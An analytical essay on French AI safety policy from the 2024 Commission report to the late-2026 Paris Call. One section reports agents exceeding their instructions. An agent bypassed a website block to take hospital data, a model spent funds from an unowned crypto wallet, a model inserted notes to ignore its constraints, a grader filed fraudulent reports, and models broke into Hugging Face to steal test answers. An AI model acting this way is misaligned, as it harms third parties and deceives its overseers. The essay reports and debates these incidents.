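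The evidence on cyber attacks does not clearly favour either side. The Commission saw no sign that AI would permanently tip the balance towards criminals, provided that defenders adopted it too. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, a skill equally useful for repairing software and for breaking into it. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of their work, adds that restricting harmful uses can also slow the development of defensive tools. The Commission's forecast has not been disproved, mostly because it ruled out only a permanent advantage for criminals.

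### Agents that exceeded their instructions

The Commission's dark scenario did not include loss of control, but real cases of AI agents acting outside their instructions accumulated in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had hacked into the AI start-up Hugging Face. Anthropic said the same month that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026).

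OpenAI then started to publish cases of misalignment, which roughly means a model doing things that its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September, came with six reports. By the middle of October there were 19, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported in the magazine *Fortune*. They include these:

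- An agent working on a research task downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. The site had blocked its first request, and the agent found a way around the block. Several times its written reasoning raised the question of whether this was ethical.
- During a test, a model made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. It had come across the wallet's details in public, and its written reasoning described the funds as "effectively abandoned".
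- An unreleased research model inserted instructions into its own notes to disregard its normal constraints.
- A model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found.

Yoshua Bengio thinks training may have caused the Hugging Face incident. If an automated grader fails to detect a cheat, it rewards the cheat like any other success, which makes cheating more likely. In the hospital case, the grader did not consistently flag the agent's conduct and marked some of the agent's answers correct.

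By themselves, these cases are not evidence that AI will cause human extinction. The agents overstepped while trying to finish assigned tasks, the harm was limited, and OpenAI could investigate and change its systems afterwards. To threaten humanity, an AI system would have to keep operating despite determined human opposition and do enormous damage. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a lasting loss of control, though the systems were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. They based that judgment on evidence from before December 2025, which did not include these incidents.

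The incidents are better evidence about warnings. These came in a fairly mild form, as the Commission's picture of gradual progress would suggest, but people were slow to notice them. Forlini writes that the four cases OpenAI added in October all dated from June, and that the company learned of three of them only in August or September. OpenAI classed two of the four as "critical". If OpenAI needed two or three months to notice cases in its own records, to which it has full access, a French public evaluator would probably need longer. Testing before release has also become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

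Some researchers think this way of describing the incidents is wrong. Among them are the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, both longstanding critics of the AI industry. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？* ("Opinion: is 'superintelligence' getting close?"), an essay in the Japanese edition of *MIT Technology Review*, they argue that the hacking incident was fundamentally a security failure, and that talk of a "rogue model" shifts the blame from a company to its product. They think the company should be held responsible, and they don't see the incident as a sign that superintelligence is near.

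Gebru and Bender have a good point about responsibility, and even Bengio's explanation leads back to choices OpenAI made in training. Poor security explains how a system could reach Hugging Face, but not why it attacked. OpenAI responded to both problems by strengthening its security, cutting models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, and improving how it graded their behaviour. Gebru and Bender's argument is strongest against people who treat each incident as a step towards extinction. It has less force against the critics' more modest complaint that the Commission should have discussed loss of control properly.

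### Jobs

The Commission expected AI to have a generally favourable effect on employment, which the critics called unfounded. So far the overall figures support the Commission. Bengio and colleagues report that early evidence shows no effect on total employment, even though at least 700 million people were using the leading AI systems every week. But they also found signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations, such as writing. The Commission hoped AI would take over boring tasks, but that would not help people who can't find a first job.

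These findings are international, and AI use varies widely between countries. In some, more than half the population uses it. The Commission itself reported that French companies were slow to adopt AI, so both the gains and the losses may reach France later.

The evidence also comes from a period when AI could do much less. At the end of 2025, agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but few jobs consist of such tasks. Longer time horizons don't directly predict job losses. METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do a professional's daily work, because its test tasks need little background knowledge, come from a few technical fields, and rarely involve dealing with other people.

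Like the Commission, some economists expect new jobs to make up for those that AI takes over, while others expect widespread automation to reduce employment and wages considerably. Total employment has not fallen, so nobody has yet been able to test whether new professions would replace the old ones fast enough.

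## French policy after the report, from the Paris summit to 2026

The Commission had advised France to watch for dangerous AI and respond as it appeared, so France had to decide who would do the monitoring. In January 2024, two months before the report, the Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank, had proposed a French AI authority, but the Commission preferred a network of existing bodies. The government announced an evaluation centre in May 2024. On 31 January 2025, ten days before the Paris summit, it launched INESIA, the national institute for evaluating and securing AI.

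### INESIA

INESIA is an institute mainly in name. According to Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy*, it has no legal personality, and the state created no new organisation for it. It brings together four public bodies:

- ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national institute for computer science research
- LNE, the national testing laboratory
- PEReN, the economy ministry's centre of expertise on digital regulation

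The economy ministry's business directorate steers INESIA with the SGDSN, the general secretariat for defence and national security. The Commission wanted something similar when it advised against a single AI safety office. Safety advocates also gained something, since INESIA gave France a place in the international network of AI safety institutes.

LNE (2025) says INESIA's purpose is to protect national security and foster public trust, which it considers fundamental to the widespread adoption of AI. The government strategy document *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025) also presents the institute as a source of trust, alongside public "AI cafés" and help for teachers. The Commission had reasoned similarly. But an evaluator whose job is partly to encourage adoption may be in an awkward position if it finds a reason to delay a product.

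The members' experience is uneven. LNE had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotics systems over about fifteen years. On 7 February 2025, ANSSI presented an early piece of joint work, an analysis of cyber risk, with the other three members as well as the data protection authority and the defence ministry's AI agency. The analysis covered attacks on AI systems but not attacks that AI systems might carry out.

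Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) reports that INESIA published the first of its own work on 7 December 2026. That was 22 months after its launch, and over roughly the same period the time horizon of the best public models doubled more than four times.

INESIA has no legal personality, so it presumably depends on its members' budgets. In September 2026 Inria started a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026). This programme alone nearly matches the €15 million the Commission had requested for evaluation over five years.

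### The Paris summit

France hosted the third international AI summit on 10 and 11 February 2025 and named it the AI Action Summit. Britain had called the first, in November 2023, the AI Safety Summit, and South Korea had left "safety" out of the title of the second. President Macron put Anne Bouverot, the Commission's former co-chair, in charge of preparing the Paris summit.

Safety advocates were furious about the result. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* accuses Macron of turning a safety summit into a showcase for French technology companies. The organisers gave the first International AI Safety Report a side event while company executives took the main stage. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the summit declaration's lack of action on catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic,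 called the summit a "missed opportunity".

Transformer also writes that Bouverot dismissed existential risks as "science fiction". It quotes only those two words and doesn't say where she used them, so they are weak evidence of what she was arguing. If she meant existential risks in general, she had moved away from the report of the Commission she co-chaired, which called such risks hypothetical but asked for vigilance.

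The organisers wanted the Paris summit to cover more than safety. Their declaration was on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and they secured voluntary commitments to study AI's effects on the environment. About 60 countries signed the declaration, roughly twice as many as in Britain. A broad declaration gives countries without an AI industry a reason to take part. But France did not need to drop the warning of "catastrophic" harm to get China and India, the two largest signatories, to sign, since both had signed the British declaration that contained it.

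The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration, apparently for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that the AI future would not be won by "handwringing about safety". The British government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", an objection much closer to the critics' complaint.

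MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, welcomed the summit's sidelining of existential risk, which he argues had always distracted governments from real dangers. He took the title from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who had complained that the summit "guillotined" the work begun in Britain. MacCarthy wanted public institutes to test the most advanced models for dangers including chemical and biological weapons made by non-experts, new kinds of cyber attack, disinformation and bias, and he was not arguing for less regulation. He was more worried about weapons than the Commission was.

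MacCarthy's position is coherent, and a government could adopt it without any view on extinction, but the two kinds of risk are hard to separate. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it was both a cyber attack, which MacCarthy counts as a real risk, and a case of AI acting outside its developer's control, which he calls far-fetched. An institute that tested models only for criminal misuse could miss what they might do unprompted.

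### What became of the Commission's proposals

The World AI Organization that the Commission proposed does not exist. In September 2026, a group of national leaders was still only proposing to look into an international oversight mechanism. There was more progress on the Commission's other large international proposal, a fund for AI in the public interest. At the summit, France and its partners launched Current AI, a foundation with an initial $400 million, led by Martin Tisné, who had sat on the Commission.

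Macron announced €109 billion for AI in France, mostly private money for data centres. The state invested €1.1 billion in the 2023-2025 phase of its national AI strategy, according to an assessment on Vie publique, a government information site. That is under €400 million a year, compared with the €5 billion a year the Commission requested. The comparison is rough, because the phase began before the report came out and the Commission's total covered more than this strategy. Still, France clearly did not adopt the Commission's budget, and the private investors who filled part of the gap had little reason to pay for public evaluation.

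### Delaying the AI Act

France also supported the "Digital Omnibus", an EU law to postpone parts of the AI Act. According to CeSIA's May 2026 newsletter, *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA*, the law would delay the obligations on high-risk systems by nearly two years. CeSIA saw this as a retreat from protecting citizens and doubted that the European Commission would enforce the Act against American companies.

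The delay is harder to reconcile with the French Commission's report than with the critics' warnings about extinction. High-risk systems are mostly tools for particular uses, such as recruitment and medicine, and their typical failures are errors and discrimination, the harms that the French Commission wanted governments to deal with first. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which matter more for catastrophic risk, had started to apply in August 2025. So by backing the delay, France weakened the part of the Act that best matched its own experts' priorities. There is a practical case for postponing rules when the technical standards that companies need are late, but late standards don't make the harms less urgent.

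### The call for red lines

In September 2025, CeSIA, The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. More than 200 prominent people signed it, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibited uses and behaviours of AI systems, and to enforce the agreement.

A red line is a narrower request than the pause that Pause IA wants, because developers could keep training stronger models as long as those models did not cross it. For example, a ban on systems that copy themselves to other computers without permission would not affect medical AI. The hard part is verification, since inspectors would need a reliable test of whether a model can or will do what is banned, and CeSIA's own research had found such tools unreliable.

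### Public opinion

CeSIA then commissioned a poll from the firm OpinionWay and published the results shortly before a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris on 29 May 2026. Only 8% of respondents wanted to accelerate AI development in France and Europe, while 42% wanted to slow it sharply or pause it temporarily. Safety, rights and ethics were the preferred direction for AI for 62% of respondents, while 21% chose performance and innovation. Some 78% were worried that AI could help design chemical or biological weapons, and 75% feared losing control of certain AI systems. CeSIA reports that majorities across the political spectrum supported every regulation in the survey, including compulsory independent audits and incident reporting.

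An advocacy group paid for this poll and published neither the full questions nor the sample size with these results. One question combined safety with rights and ethics, so someone worried only about discrimination would have given the same answer as someone worried about extinction. "Losing control of certain AI systems" could cover anything from a faulty delivery robot to a global disaster. The answers are good evidence that few French people want their government to speed up, but weaker evidence that the public shares CeSIA's priorities.

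The French Commission had cited a 2023 poll in which 68% of French respondents favoured a pause. That figure is not directly comparable with the 42% in CeSIA's poll three years later. Half of CeSIA's respondents gave some answer other than speeding up, slowing sharply or pausing, and when a question has more options, fewer people usually choose each one. In both polls, public opinion was much more cautious than French policy. Macron had promised at the summit that "France will accelerate".

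### The turn of 2026

Parliament changed its tone before the government did. Nobody had brought up the loss of control over AI at its science office in March 2024, but the subject came up at another hearing on 2 April 2026, as the Assemblée nationale's *Où va l'IA* (2026) records. Raja Chatila, a robotics researcher on the office's scientific council, asked whether human control would always be possible and called research on AI safety very important. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau of Inria said that AI agents raised many questions about cybersecurity, loss of control and regulation. Alexandre Sabatou, a member of parliament, contrasted Yann Le Cun's prediction that progress would soon run into a hard barrier with Yoshua Bengio's view that general AI might arrive very quickly.

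France held the G7 presidency in 2026, and by May it had made international consensus on AI safety one of its digital priorities. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot explains why he took later break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to the UN Security Council during France's month as chair. OpenAI's models had got past the barriers meant to keep them off the internet and entered Hugging Face, a Franco-American company, to steal the answers to an exercise. Versions of Anthropic's Claude had broken into a company's systems and tried to release malicious code under false identities.

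Barrot concludes that AI models can act outside the framework their designers intended, and that when they do, they are "a very real threat" ("une menace bien réelle"). He adds that it would be naive to think governments know about every incident. On 23 September 2026, the Council heard from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Barrot was writing about security incidents, and calling those a serious threat does not imply accepting that AI might cause human extinction.

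French policy was not entirely consistent that week. On 21 September, the leaders of more than 20 countries, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, had declared that the most advanced AI must stay under human control, and had asked for safety tests before release and for independent evaluation. France didn't sign. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* warns against reading France's absence as opposition, and reports that the minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, had not commented. France may have preferred to lead its own initiative.

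On 14 October, Macron devoted a whole defence council to AI, a format he also uses for subjects such as nuclear weapons. But Loupia (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace*, points out that companies' new security obligations depended on a cybersecurity bill that the National Assembly had still not debated in full session, almost two years after the EU's deadline. Passing that bill would have done more than the meeting to address concerns about the report's thin treatment of cyber defence.

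### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, Macron hosted about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video, and announced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. He said AI involved "real risks to our collective security". The published lists of signatories differ. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face and Mistral. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) counts six countries and ten companies, adding the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary joined the discussion.

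The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens with the benefits of AI, much as the Commission's report did. Its later commitments are closer to what the critics wanted.

- Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models. It is to cover misuse for cyber attacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and also risks from growing autonomy and misalignment, "including loss of control".
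- Developers will disclose the known risks of their models and install ways to shut them down, including during training and internal use.
- The signatories will publish evaluation results that are not sensitive in a standard format, and share information about serious incidents.
- Governments will offer confidential channels for employees who report systemic risks.

The developers defend the benefits of open models but acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique that removes a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. This acknowledgement goes further than the Commission did, and Mistral signed it even though the company publishes open models.

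Stanciuc reports that CeSIA said the Call lacked teeth. The wording supports this criticism, since the signatories set no deadlines, penalties or common limit beyond which a model is too dangerous to release. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories agree to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help with incident reporting. They promise strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this binds nobody until an authority sets or recognises some. Barrot himself had noted that the summer's incidents happened after OpenAI and Anthropic had pledged to secure their models better, and the Call consists largely of further pledges from those two companies and others.

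The Call also did not replace the older policy of competing for AI leadership. On 2 December the Élysée announced in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) a public-private initiative for European research in "sovereign" AI. It published a second "Paris call" the same day, for European technological leadership and competitiveness.

### Did the critics change French policy?

By late 2026 the government was saying things about loss of control that the critics had said in 2024, but this does not show that the critics persuaded it. Barrot cited the July incidents as the reason for going to the Security Council, and the government could have learned of those incidents without CeSIA. In its May newsletter, CeSIA had suggested that another outside event, the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, might change minds even in Washington.

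The timing also suggests that the critics did not play a large role. By February 2025, CeSIA had spent most of a year meeting officials and contributing to the summit's consultation, yet the summit still went against its position. France may have had its own interest in the later change. Boursorama describes the country as far behind the United States and China in building models and trying to gain influence in AI safety instead.

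But the incidents cannot explain everything, since the G7 priority and the April hearing came before them. CeSIA and its allies may have helped make loss of control a normal subject for French officials, so that ministers already understood the concept when the break-ins happened. Confirming this would require an official's account or internal papers.
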